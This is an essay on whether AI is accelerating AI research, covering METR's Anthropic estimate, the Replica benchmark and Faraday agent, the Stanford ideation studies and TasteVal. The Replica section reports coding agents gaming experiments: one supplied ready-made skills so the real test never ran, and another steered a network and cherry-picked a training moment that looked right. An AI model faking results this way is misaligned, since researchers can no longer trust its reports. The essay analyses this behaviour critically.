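OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by Epoch's list of tasks. In January 2026, research and infrastructure code was the largest category. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and experiment monitoring. Several teams had held office hours for colleagues whose experiments would not run. Attendance fell during the year, and one team stopped holding them. The agents had taken over much of the work that Owen's participants had described as slow.

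High-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output, and OpenAI writes that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The small share is weak evidence on its own, because the amount of text an activity produces, like the hours it takes, is a poor measure of its importance. For example, an agent can recommend abandoning a project in one sentence. OpenAI's figures on supervision are more informative. Agents did much of the engineering, but over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

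OpenAI does not estimate an overall speed-up from these observations. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks.

The obvious ways of measuring a speed-up have serious problems. Asking people is unreliable. In a 2025 METR experiment, which Kwa cites, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Timing people with and without AI has also become difficult. METR (2026) reported in February that many programmers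 no longer want to take part in experiments that require them to work without AI, and that those who run several agents at once are hard to time.

Later in the year, METR also looked for acceleration in the models themselves. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data that the company let it examine. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on an index of benchmark scores since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

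METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. It is also unclear how well the estimate applies to messier work, since much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Faster progress on such tasks does not show that the models' research judgment has improved at the same rate.

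METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and they guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered this judgment substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the 80 percent is too high. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computers for their experiments, and these computers also contribute to the acceleration. Counting them separately reduces AI's share to less than half. Someone measuring what the agents' labor achieves by itself should leave out the extra computers, but someone predicting what a company will do once it has such agents should probably include them.

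The dispute also affects how much of the speedup engineering alone could explain. Suppose that coding takes half of researchers' time and that they keep the same mix of work. Instant coding would then double their output, which by Greenblatt's rule would make progress about 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55). If AI labor sped up progress by more than that, either engineering took more than half of researchers' time, or researchers found good uses for the extra experiments, or AI was helping with more than engineering.

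The public evidence cannot settle which. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In April, in a document that Kwa quotes, Anthropic had described the acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". At that time it put the overall effect well below a doubling. By August its private estimate was just under a doubling, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and it thought that figure was more likely too high than too low.

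The participants in the 2024 interviews were right that engineering would be automated first, and the six who expected this to speed up research significantly were probably right too. Most of them expected it to happen later than it did. Their accuracy doesn't show that replication scores predicted the acceleration, because neither company compared its models' scores with the gains that followed.

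### Acceleration without an automated researcher

Daniel Paleka's *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* explains why a company might benefit so much from agents that are poor researchers. Paleka argues that nobody knows how to train research taste reliably, because evidence about whether an idea was good is sparse and arrives late. But AI without taste can still speed up research if it shortens the time between a researcher's idea and the result. It can turn instructions into code, run experiments, look for suspicious logic, notice anomalies in the data and warn people when a run goes wrong. These tasks take a lot of time, and companies can train AI to do them because there are many examples with clear signs of success.

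The title overstates the case. If agents are bad at choosing ideas, people still have to choose them, and the time this takes limits the speed-up, as the formula shows. An agent might also finish all the engineering in a project and still fail at the research. But Paleka is right that a company can do research much faster long before it has an AI that can run a project alone. Tests of autonomous research could therefore miss a large acceleration while it is happening.

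Replication tests should do better, because they cover most of the tasks on Paleka's list. Their main weakness as a measure of acceleration is that the agent works alone. Five of Owen's eight participants suggested measuring how much more productive researchers become with AI tools instead of how well agents do alone. An agent rebuilding a paper can't learn what a particular researcher wants or ask about an unclear instruction, as an assistant can. At OpenAI, a person stepped in at least once during most of the longer tasks that agents completed. Some of those agents needed only a few minutes of a researcher's help, but might have failed the same tasks on a replication test, where one mistake can lose most of the credit.

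## Replication as training for research, in people and in the Faraday agent

Many people get started in machine learning by reproducing published papers. Some defenders of replication tests argue that this also builds the skills needed for discovery, so an agent that learns to replicate well should be getting closer to doing its own research. If so, a rising score would reflect more than faster engineering. The argument is based on human experience, which supports only part of it.

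### Eight months on one paper

In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), Matthew Rahtz describes a side project in which he reproduced a paper by OpenAI and DeepMind. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Programmers normally write the rule for the reward. In the OpenAI and DeepMind paper, people instead watch pairs of short clips of the program's behavior and pick the better one, and a second program, the reward predictor, learns from their choices.

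Rahtz expected the project to take three months, an estimate he thought was pessimistic, but it took about eight. He spent about $850 on cloud computing, which included 442 hours on graphics processors. Most of the work was debugging. Getting the code to work in even a simple test environment took four times as long as writing the first version.

Rahtz took a couple of months to find one problem. Programs like this often learn badly unless the programmer rescales their inputs to a standard range. He had rescaled the images for the part that chose actions, but not for the reward predictor. The predictor's accuracy looked fine, so he had no obvious reason to suspect it. Then he fed in the difference between successive images instead of the images themselves, and learning improved sharply, more than it should have. When he asked why, he realized that the subtraction removed the unchanging background,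 which hinted at a scaling problem.

Another time, correcting a mistake made things worse. The reward predictor processed the two clips with identical copies of a network, and dropout switched off random parts of each copy during training. Rahtz had accidentally let dropout switch off different parts in each copy. When he made the parts match, training stopped working completely, although the predictor seemed as accurate as before.

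The work was closer to investigation than to routine programming, and Rahtz compares it to being stuck on a math problem. Some runs took 10 hours, so he learned to think for longer before starting one, sometimes for several days. He kept a log of his hypotheses and what he wanted to find out from each run. When he repeated a run that had worked, the same settings succeeded only one time in three.

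He concluded that his engineering had improved a lot. But his real aim had been to get better at research, and he wrote, "I don't feel like my machine learning research ability improved much". He thought the harder part of research was finding ideas that are interesting but also concrete and feasible, which takes taste and a wide knowledge of concepts. He suspected he would have learned more about this by reading influential papers and writing critiques of them.

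One person's impression of one project is weak evidence. Rahtz may also have underrated what he learned, since following up small anomalies and planning informative runs are useful in any research. But the question and the method came from the paper, so he got little practice at choosing either.

*Why Can't I Reproduce Their Results?* (2020), an essay by a computer graphics researcher, calls reproducing papers "the learning-by-rote of academia" and says the exercise is meant to make students familiar enough with the work to attempt it again without fear. The essay also argues that skillful work on an ordinary idea usually beats clumsy work on a good one. If that is right, students who learn to replicate have much of what they need to get good results, even if replication doesn't teach them to find ideas.

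### Replication as a test for people

People also reproduce papers to find out whether they are suited to the work. *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) is an interview with Daniel Ziegler and Catherine Olsson, who had both left PhD programs and joined AI companies. Ziegler prepared for his OpenAI interviews by spending six weeks on a list of 50 important reinforcement learning papers. He read one or two a day and reproduced a handful, sometimes coding for 12 hours a day. OpenAI hired him. He advised others to spend a couple of days trying to replicate a paper, because they would soon notice whether they found it unbearable.

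OpenAI hired Ziegler as a research engineer, and his job was mainly to build and test prototypes of other people's ideas. That work is close to replication, so the exercise was a sensible test for the job. He estimated that perhaps 75 percent of a machine-learning researcher's work is the same as an engineer's. The researcher also has to know the literature well and come up with new directions. Ziegler hoped to develop his own research agenda, but he had been at OpenAI for only about four months, so his case doesn't show whether skill at replication predicts success in developing one.

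Olsson said that reimplementing papers can leave beginners unsure how to start or whether they are making progress, and that she had had more success studying published code line by line. She also stressed how much luck matters in getting hired, and Ziegler agreed. Ziegler also had a strong background in computer science and some research experience before he began. Wiblin and Harris give no figures on people who prepared in the same way and failed to get a job, so the evidence is anecdotal even for a link between replication and success as an engineer.

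### Why the same test can mislead about machines

Suppose that replication predicts research success well among people. A laboratory asks 100 applicants to replicate a paper, and 20 succeed. Ten of those 20 later do good original research, compared with eight of the 80 who failed. An applicant who passes therefore has a 50 percent chance of doing good research, compared with 18 percent for all applicants, so the laboratory would be right to use the test.

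The test could work this well even if replicating papers did nothing to help people have ideas. Abilities tend to be correlated in people. Someone who can rebuild a difficult paper has probably read many others, understands why researchers run particular experiments, and can keep going when nothing works. All of this also helps with original research.

The 50 percent figure describes those applicants, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for an agent that acquired the skill differently. Training a model on millions of automatically checked programming tasks may improve its coding far more than its judgment about what to investigate. Psychologists use the term dissociation when someone has one ability but lacks another that normally comes with it. For example, some people can still write after a stroke but cannot read what they have written. Machines may have much stranger combinations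 of abilities, because their developers choose what to train.

Practice can weaken the link between replication and research ability in people too. If all 100 applicants spent six weeks practicing replication, more would pass. But if Rahtz's experience is typical, few of the additional people who passed would have become better at finding ideas, so passing would be weaker evidence of research ability than before.

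Cronbach and Meehl's check on coaching addresses this problem by testing whether training that raises a test score also improves the ability the test is supposed to measure. In August 2026 the London company Inherent reported something close to the first half of that check, which is showing that training raises the score.

### An agent that learned to rebuild figures

Falck and colleagues at Inherent built Replica, a collection of 310 tasks drawn from 100 papers about machine learning and its uses in science. In each task, an agent must run an experiment to recreate one figure of results that has been removed from a paper. The agent gets the rest of the paper, the figure's caption, one hour, and one-seventh of a powerful graphics processor. It may use the internet, but not to find the original paper or code based on it. If the experiment is too large for the hour, the agent must run the most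 faithful smaller version it can.

The team used 242 tasks for training and held back the other 68, all from papers that apply AI to other sciences. Its agent, Faraday, is a fairly small language model whose instructions forbid it to write code. Faraday plans the work, gives programming jobs to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, reads the results and decides what to do next. In each round of training, it made eight attempts at each of ten tasks. A language-model judge scored the attempts, and the training made the choices that led to higher-scoring attempts more likely.

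This division of labor helps show what replication requires besides programming. The team also had Codex attempt the tasks alone, using the same model, GPT-5.5, that wrote Faraday's code. On the held-back tasks, Faraday scored on average 8 percent higher than Codex and 6 percent higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and it beat both on 60 percent of the tasks. Because GPT-5.5 wrote the code in both cases, the gap between Faraday and Codex must come from Faraday's decisions about what to build and run, or from a better sense of what the judge rewards. Before this training, the small model did worse than any other agent in the comparison, even with Codex's help.

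Some of the coding agents' failures look like dissociations. One figure from Voyager, a game-playing agent that collects a library of skills as it explores, tests whether those skills help with new tasks. Faraday ran the exploration and then tried the skills on new tasks. Claude's best attempt supplied a ready-made library that included skills for solving the test tasks, so it never tested whether exploration helped. In another case, Codex could not get a network to learn a rhythm, so it steered the network toward the expected behavior and then picked a moment in training when the result looked right.

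A person who could program Voyager would almost certainly see that supplying the skills in advance defeats the purpose of the experiment. The coding agents either did not see this or did not act on it. Falck and colleagues had Claude revise the instructions for Codex 24 times. The final version included long warnings against such shortcuts, but Codex scored little better with it than with the original. The team took its examples from the tasks where Faraday had its largest leads, so the examples don't show how common these failures are. They do support the view that replication tests more than coding, since these agents could code and still failed to carry out the experiment.

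### What papers leave out

Inherent argues that replication works as training for research because recovering what a paper omits takes the same kind of exploration as open-ended research. In the company's announcement, Falck and colleagues add that papers report what worked but not the failures that came first, so agents must recover the "99% perspiration" missing from the page.

This combines two kinds of omission. A replicator needs the missing details of the method that worked, but not the methods that failed. Whoever devised the picture-dropping rule may first have tried dropping the hardest pictures, or showing them more often, but a replicator can ignore these alternatives. Recovering missing details takes hypotheses and tests, as Rahtz found, but the paper still saves the replicator most of the search for a method.

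The missing details also vary in importance. Ziegler told Wiblin and Harris that he and a housemate could not match OpenAI's published results with a program that learned to play Atari games. By reading OpenAI's code, they discovered that the main cause was the exact way it prepared the game images, which mattered more than the bugs they fixed. *challenges of spinning up* (2023), an account of learning the field by implementing standard algorithms, likewise reports that descriptions sometimes omit very important details, and describes wanting to consult existing code more readily. Agents doing Replica tasks have to work without existing code to consult.

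*Why Can't I Reproduce Their Results?* argues, by contrast, that many of the unexplained settings in neural networks often matter very little. It compares them to the "Open Doors" button on London Underground trains, which tourists press but Londoners know does nothing. A replicator can make a reasonable guess at such a setting and move on without exploring it.

A language model may also remember a detail that a person would have to discover. For example, public code for preparing Atari images is easy to find, and a model that saw it in training can repeat it. Falck and colleagues accept that some of their papers, including the figures, were in the models' training data. They argue that no model can have learned how the figures were produced, because nobody recorded the process. That is a fair point about failed runs and abandoned settings, but many researchers publish the final details in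 their code.

All the agents did worse on newer papers. Falck and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained less about these papers, and that newer experiments need more computing power, which makes them harder to reproduce at a smaller scale. Recall of training data therefore probably helps with older papers, but it doesn't explain Faraday's lead well, because they report that Faraday had less trouble than the other agents with recent research.

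### Fitting an experiment into an hour

The time limit is a better reason to compare replication with research than the missing details are. PaperBench supplies clarifications from the original authors, but an agent on Replica has to work out for itself how to fit an experiment into an hour.

Suppose the picture-dropping paper used a million pictures and 90 epochs, and the replicator has one-twentieth of that computation. Cutting the training to four or five epochs would ruin the experiment, because the rule drops a picture only after three correct epochs in a row and would have almost no time to save computation. Keeping all 90 epochs and using 50,000 pictures would give the rule enough time, but the program might quickly memorize such a small collection, and then the rule would drop nearly everything. The replicator has to work out what the result depends on and preserve it. Researchers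 face the same problem whenever they test an idea on a small scale before a large run.

Falck and colleagues think these decisions teach skills that open-ended research needs, and some of Faraday's choices were good. One figure shows that models predict the forces between atoms better with more training data. Faraday repeated the experiment five times at each amount of data and reported how much the results varied, whereas Codex's best attempt ran it only once per amount. The team also asked researchers who had written four of the original papers to comment on Faraday's work. Their comments included praise for a "nice and clever toy task design" and a complaint that a problem Faraday had selected was "probably too easy".

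Even so, the paper describes the trend that the small version should show, so a replicator can recognize a badly scaled-down experiment more easily than the rule's inventors could have.

### Whether the judge measures research taste

Replica's judge, which also runs on GPT-5.5, reads the code and the record of the attempt, because comparing a small experiment's figure with the original is not enough to score it. The judge scores how closely the figure resembles the original, how well it supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests that claim, how well the agent used its resources, and whether the agent was honest. It follows a rubric that another model writes for each task.

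In the announcement, Falck and colleagues say that a human study validated the judge as capturing the research taste of experts. In the study, 19 people who had or were studying for PhDs ranked six attempts at the same figure, and the team compared their rankings with the judge's. The measure of agreement, Kendall's tau, runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. It is easier to interpret as the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order:

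| Comparison | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| The judge with itself, on a second try | 0.66 | 83% |
| Two human experts | 0.30 | 65% |
| The judge and a human expert | 0.19 | about 60% |
| A simpler judge and a human expert | 0.15 | about 58% |
| Random rankings | 0 | 50% |

Six attempts make 15 pairs. The judge and an expert agreed on about nine of them, compared with the seven or eight expected by chance. The judge agreed with itself much more often, which makes training more stable but doesn't show that its preferences are right.

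An agreement of 0.30 between experts is too low a standard for a judge of taste, so the gap between 0.19 and 0.30 understates the shortfall. Each expert's ranking reflects shared taste as well as personal quirks or mistakes, and both experts' quirks reduce the agreement between them. A judge that captured the shared taste perfectly would agree with an individual expert more closely than another expert does. If the figures behave like ordinary correlations and the quirks are independent, it would score about √0.30, or 0.55.

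The choice of tasks probably made the judge look worse than it usually is. The team picked ten tasks on which its two judges disagreed strongly, and when the judges put a pair in opposite orders, an expert can agree with only one of them. Experts sided with the rubric judge on 63 percent of the disputed pairs, which could plausibly be due to chance.

A second study also supports the judge's scores. Experts ranked attempts by Faraday, Claude and Codex on tasks where the judge had put Faraday well ahead of both rivals. They put Faraday first in 29 of 41 rankings, compared with about 14 expected by chance. The experts' general agreement with the judge matters because the same judge was used to train Faraday. The study does not show that experts would prefer Faraday on an average task.

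Most of what research taste involves went untested. The experts compared finished attempts to answer a question someone else had chosen. They did not decide whether the question was worth asking, or whether to abandon the project and try something else.

### Twenty altered papers

Falck and colleagues also tried to test Faraday beyond replication. They chose ten papers at random and had Claude Opus 4.8 create two altered tasks from each. One kept the paper's claim but changed the data, and the other kept the setting but changed the claim, usually to its opposite. For example, the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training networks, shows that training can become unstable without a correction step. One altered task kept this claim but replaced the handwritten digits with pictures of clothing, and the other changed the claim to say that the step was unnecessary. Claude rewrote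 the text, the caption and the target figure to match, so an agent would gain little from remembering the published result.

Faraday scored higher than Codex on 19 of the 20 tasks. The team concludes that "in a weak sense" Faraday innovates better than a leading model, but warns that nobody had validated the judge on tasks of this kind.

That warning matters especially for the altered claims. If the original finding was right, a careful experiment will often contradict the altered paper. The sample rubrics that Falck and colleagues publish reward evidence for a paper's claim, but they also give credit to an agent that openly reports a conflicting result. An agent could therefore score well either by finding a special case in which the false claim holds or by showing that the claim is false. Only the second would be a useful discovery, and the scores do not distinguish the two.

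A change of data is easier to interpret. Testing the rule for dropping pictures on sound recordings would be modest but real research, and an agent that could adapt the experiment would be useful. But the altered paper still supplies the question, the method and the expected answer, so a high score is only weak evidence that the agent would have thought of any of them.

The experiment also leaves the coaching question open because it compared Faraday only with Codex, not with the same small model before training. To test this, Inherent would have to give both versions of the model an open question and see whether the trained one did better research.

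Inherent has a financial interest in the answer. It raised $50 million in its first funding round, according to Tech.eu's *London-based AI lab Inherent emerges from stealth with $50m raise* (2026). The Next Web's *Ex-DeepMind researchers raised $50M to build AI* (2026) describes Faraday's purpose as working out which questions are worth asking, a decision the agent never makes in Replica. If training on replication leads to innovation, the company will have a large supply of training material. Falck and colleagues estimate that three leading conferences could provide 36,000 tasks a year. To their credit, the researchers published the judge's low agreement with experts and the warning about the altered tasks. The announcement omits that warning and suggests that imagined papers could lead Faraday to "innovate without knowing it".

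The announcement also cites Michael Faraday, the agent's namesake, as a precedent. In 1821 a friend asked him to review the new field of electromagnetism, and he decided to repeat the published experiments himself. While doing so, he found a way to make a wire carrying a current move around a magnet, and so invented the electric motor. The story shows that replication can help a good scientist discover something new. But Faraday was already a well-known experimentalist, and a score for matching the earlier results would not have counted the motor.

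## Experiments that separate a research idea from its execution

Replica cannot show whether Faraday has good ideas of its own, because every task supplies one. Testing that requires comparing a model's ideas with people's and then having capable researchers try both. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford did this in two linked studies. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the scores are out of date. The design matters more, because it shows how far people can judge an idea separately from its execution.

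### Ideas on paper

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 researchers to write up one new idea each about prompting, or how to word instructions to a language model. Each researcher chose one of seven topics, such as reducing bias or improving mathematical answers, and a language model produced an idea on the same topic. The model read related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, discarded duplicates and ranked the rest. Si picked the best of the model's ideas by hand to form a third set.

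All the ideas followed one template, and a language model rewrote them in a single style. In a small check, experts could not tell which ones came from people. 79 researchers then reviewed the ideas without knowing their source. On average, they rated the model's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a gap of a little under half a standard deviation. The result held whether the team treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. Differences in feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality were small enough to be due to chance.

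The model's ideas were not compared with the researchers' best work. Thirty-seven of the 49 researchers came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43 percent of ideas they had worked on. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed with them 56 percent of the time. The rate expected by chance is 50 percent, and the rate for reviewers of full papers at a leading conference was 72 percent.

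### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, recruited 43 other researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the model's. Participants named the topics they preferred and received a random idea from one of them, without learning who or what had written it. They could change details of the experiments but not the method. They worked for 103 hours on average and wrote a four-page paper, and 58 reviewers who did not know the source of the idea scored the results out of 10:

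| Average score | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas after execution | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas after execution | How much further AI ideas fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 | 1.35 |

The extra fall in effectiveness is nearly as large as the standard deviation of individual reviews, which was about 2 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the extra fall on any of the four measures, but it could explain why the human ideas finished ahead, since 43 projects are too few to rule it out. Neither group did well, given that an overall score of 4 on the review form meant rejection from a major AI conference.

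Some of the model's plans were unrealistic. One relied on a dataset that did not exist. Six called for people to judge the results, such as native speakers of several languages, and participants replaced these judges with automatic scoring to save time and money. But even when Si and colleagues left out those six projects, the scores of the model's ideas still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

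A more important cause was that reviewers of the written ideas often assumed the method would work. One thought an idea would be worth publishing "if the experiments show significant improvements". Reviewers of the finished papers could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. This explains why scores might fall, but not why the model's fell further, because the human ideas went through the same process. Part of the reason may be that the model chose its ideas by comparing written proposals with one another and keeping the winners, which favors ideas that read well whether or not they work. The human writers had run experiments themselves and may have rejected unworkable ideas before writing anything down.

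Luck in the first round of reviews probably contributed too. The 24 AI ideas in the second study had averaged 6.0 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the first. The 19 human ideas had averaged 4.8, compared with 5.1 for all the human ideas in the first. If these differences came entirely from generous or harsh reviewers, they would account for about 0.8 of the 1.83 points, leaving about one point.

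### What execution adds to the judgment of an idea

Reviewers gave the code for both groups the same average score, 3.58 out of 5, and thought participants had followed the human and AI ideas about equally closely. Scores for the AI ideas therefore probably fell further because of the ideas themselves, not because weaker researchers carried them out. A test of execution alone, such as PaperBench, would not detect this difference, because an agent with bad ideas of its own could still get a perfect score.

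A later experiment with AI agents also suggests that the effect of a research idea can be separated from the effect of its execution. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had two models each implement the same 66 changes to machine-learning programs. For 58 of them, the two results differed by no more than a quarter of the typical spread in results between ideas. Most of the exceptions were vague ideas that left choices to the implementer, or runs that failed.

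But it is hard to tell how good an idea is before anyone executes it. In the Stanford studies, experts' overall scores for written ideas poorly predicted the overall scores after execution, with a correlation of −0.09 for the model's ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. The samples are so small, though, that either figure is compatible with a true correlation of 0.3.

For example, a reviewer of the proposal could have checked whether anyone had tried the picture-dropping rule before, but only an experiment could show how little it reduces accuracy. Researchers who cannot get experiments to work therefore have little evidence about which of their ideas are good. Skill at execution, which replication tests measure, may indirectly improve ideas if the researcher or agent learns from the results.

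### The dispute over *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, cites the first Stanford study in a footnote. It lists the study, along with a paper on an AI "co-scientist", as "some evidence" that AI systems already have "some basic research taste". The scenario's imaginary AI system of January 2027, Agent-2, is almost as good as the best human experts at research engineering, but its research taste only matches that of a 25th-percentile scientist at a leading company.

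In *AI 2027 Misrepresents Scientific Reports, Part 3*, Davies objects that the study did not test whether the ideas would lead to successful research, and that people had chosen the topics. Davies also notes that only 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on a topic were distinct, and that the model could not reliably pick out the good ones.

Davies treats the citation as support for a prediction that AI will soon be good at carrying out research, a much stronger claim than the footnote makes. But the model was bad at picking out good ideas, and this counts against even the footnote's claim, because *AI 2027* defines research taste as deciding what to study next, which experiments to run and where new paradigms might lie. The model's best attempt to separate the reviewers' favorite ideas from their least favorite was right 53 percent of the time, although human reviewers managed only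 56 percent. The ideas that Si chose by hand from the same pool also scored higher on every measure than those the model chose.

The execution study came out two months after the forecast and weakened the evidence further, since the novelty that had impressed reviewers largely disappeared. The footnote's cautious wording is still defensible given what was known in April 2025. Neither Stanford study supports a figure as precise as the 25th percentile. The forecast's distinction between the two skills has better support, and Kokotajlo and Lifland also expected choosing experiments to be harder to automate than implementing them (*Takeoff Forecast*, 2025).

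### Predicting results before running the experiment

A researcher who can predict which ideas will fail wastes fewer experiments. This is one part of research taste that can be tested, by comparing predictions with actual results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports that unmodified models, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance at predicting which of two ideas would work better.

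Contamination is a serious problem for these tests because a model may have read the published result. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), for example, draws its pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. The 2025 study tested its specially trained system on unpublished projects from the Stanford research.

Bansal and colleagues ran new experiments so that the answers would not already be published. They had models propose 288 changes to programs for eight past machine-learning competitions, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models then saw each idea and its code and predicted the new score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would improve or worsen 82 percent of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). In a simplified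 calculation, running only the idea that Opus ranked highest would achieve about 70 percent of the gain from the best idea (√0.49 = 0.7).

That is useful judgment, but the test probably overstates it. The competitions are old and public, so the models may have read about which methods do well in them. Researchers also rarely have to pick out ideas that someone meant to be harmful. Even the best model underestimated large changes, which researchers most want to find, and its accuracy varied widely between competitions.

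Recognizing a result is much easier than predicting one. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), the strongest models matched curves from completed training runs to the settings that produced them with 82 to 86 percent accuracy. Accuracy was close to chance when the matching relied on the models' own forecasts of the curves.

Models predict experimental results better when they have earlier ones to learn from. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), by researchers at Amazon and several universities, gave models knowledge drawn from past experiments. This helped them rank untried changes in the same setting, sometimes more than switching to another model did. An agent that runs experiments well can build such a record itself, which is another way execution may lead to better choices.

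### Proposing the next experiment

Choosing what to do next also requires thinking of worthwhile options. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers and asked them to propose small follow-up experiments, forecast the outcomes and rank the experiments. Another agent then attempted all 415 proposed experiments. A panel of three models judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

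The agents' top choices matched the panel's favorites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke could not show that these choices were better than the experiment each agent wrote down first. The agents were evidently better at producing reasonable experiments than at choosing among them, though the panel's judges were also models, and their ratings may have been skewed in odd ways.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models with whole research communities. Agents searched papers published up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the team compared with human papers from 2026. The proposals had only 18 percent as much in common with the human papers as those papers had with one another. The proposals often shared a problem or motivation with a human paper but rarely a specific approach or research plan.

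A model trained in 2026 could have seen some of the papers it was supposed to anticipate. Two of the six models predate 2026, and they matched more of the human ideas than the newer ones, so contamination does not seem to have raised the scores. But the low scores may be weak evidence about the best current models, since the six included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

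Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, object to this kind of scoring in general because it rewards a model for rediscovering the one path researchers happened to take. In their own benchmark, each proposal must include a possible result that would prove it wrong. Zhong and colleagues tried to meet the objection by having experts review proposals without knowing their source. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, which suggests they were weak ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. But the experts were judging ideas that nobody had executed, and the Stanford studies give good reason to distrust such judgments.

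### Choosing experiments while another agent writes the code

Two of PaperBench's creators later built *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests models on research problems without requiring them to write code. The model is given a fixed problem, such as selecting data to train a language model, and describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same one for all models and human participants, runs the experiment and reports the result. The model then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours on a graphics processor. Human experts attempted the same eight tasks, and models are compared with the best human attempt at each one.

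Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by how little computation a participant needs. If the expert uses 40 hours of computation to reach a score that a model reaches with 20, the model gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that current models can carry out research ideas but cannot choose experiments. Contamination is unlikely to explain it, because the test is new and its tasks are secret. However, the secrecy makes the tasks harder for outsiders to assess.

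The model o1 had the highest score in the 2025 PaperBench results when it was prevented from stopping early, but its multiplier on TasteVal was only 0.07. The scales are not comparable, but the model with the best replication score of its time clearly lacked expert judgment about experiments.

TasteVal makes choosing easier than it often is in research, because participants can check their progress against a clear score. When the team hid the scoring method from Claude Opus 5.0 on four tasks, the model's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. Models also handled uncertainty worse than the best experts. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, whereas the people who made the strongest attempts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation.

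An AI reviewer checked 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. Most adjusted or combined known methods. The experts' submissions had no new components either, so this result is not clear evidence that the models lack originality. The tasks may reward good combinations of existing methods, and much successful research consists of such combinations.

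TasteVal covers 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, so its results could help test whether replication scores predict taste. Jaffe and Sherburn instead compare the results with a general index of AI capability, and the multipliers follow that index closely. Replication scores have probably risen with general capability too, so comparing models of the same generation would be more informative.

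Jaffe and Sherburn count picking interesting problems as part of research taste, but TasteVal does not test this skill because every task provides the problem.

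## InnovationEval, in which agents seek a method or are given it

If an agent does badly when it has to find a method but well when given one, it lacks ideation. If it does badly both times, at least part of the problem is execution. Epoch AI came close to making this comparison in InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Agents tried to solve a problem that human researchers had recently solved. Some had never encountered the human solution, some had probably memorized it, and one was given the paper.

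The human solution was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026).

### How SDPO works

A language model first learns from a huge amount of text. Developers then train it further on tasks such as programming, in a stage called post-training. The model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token.

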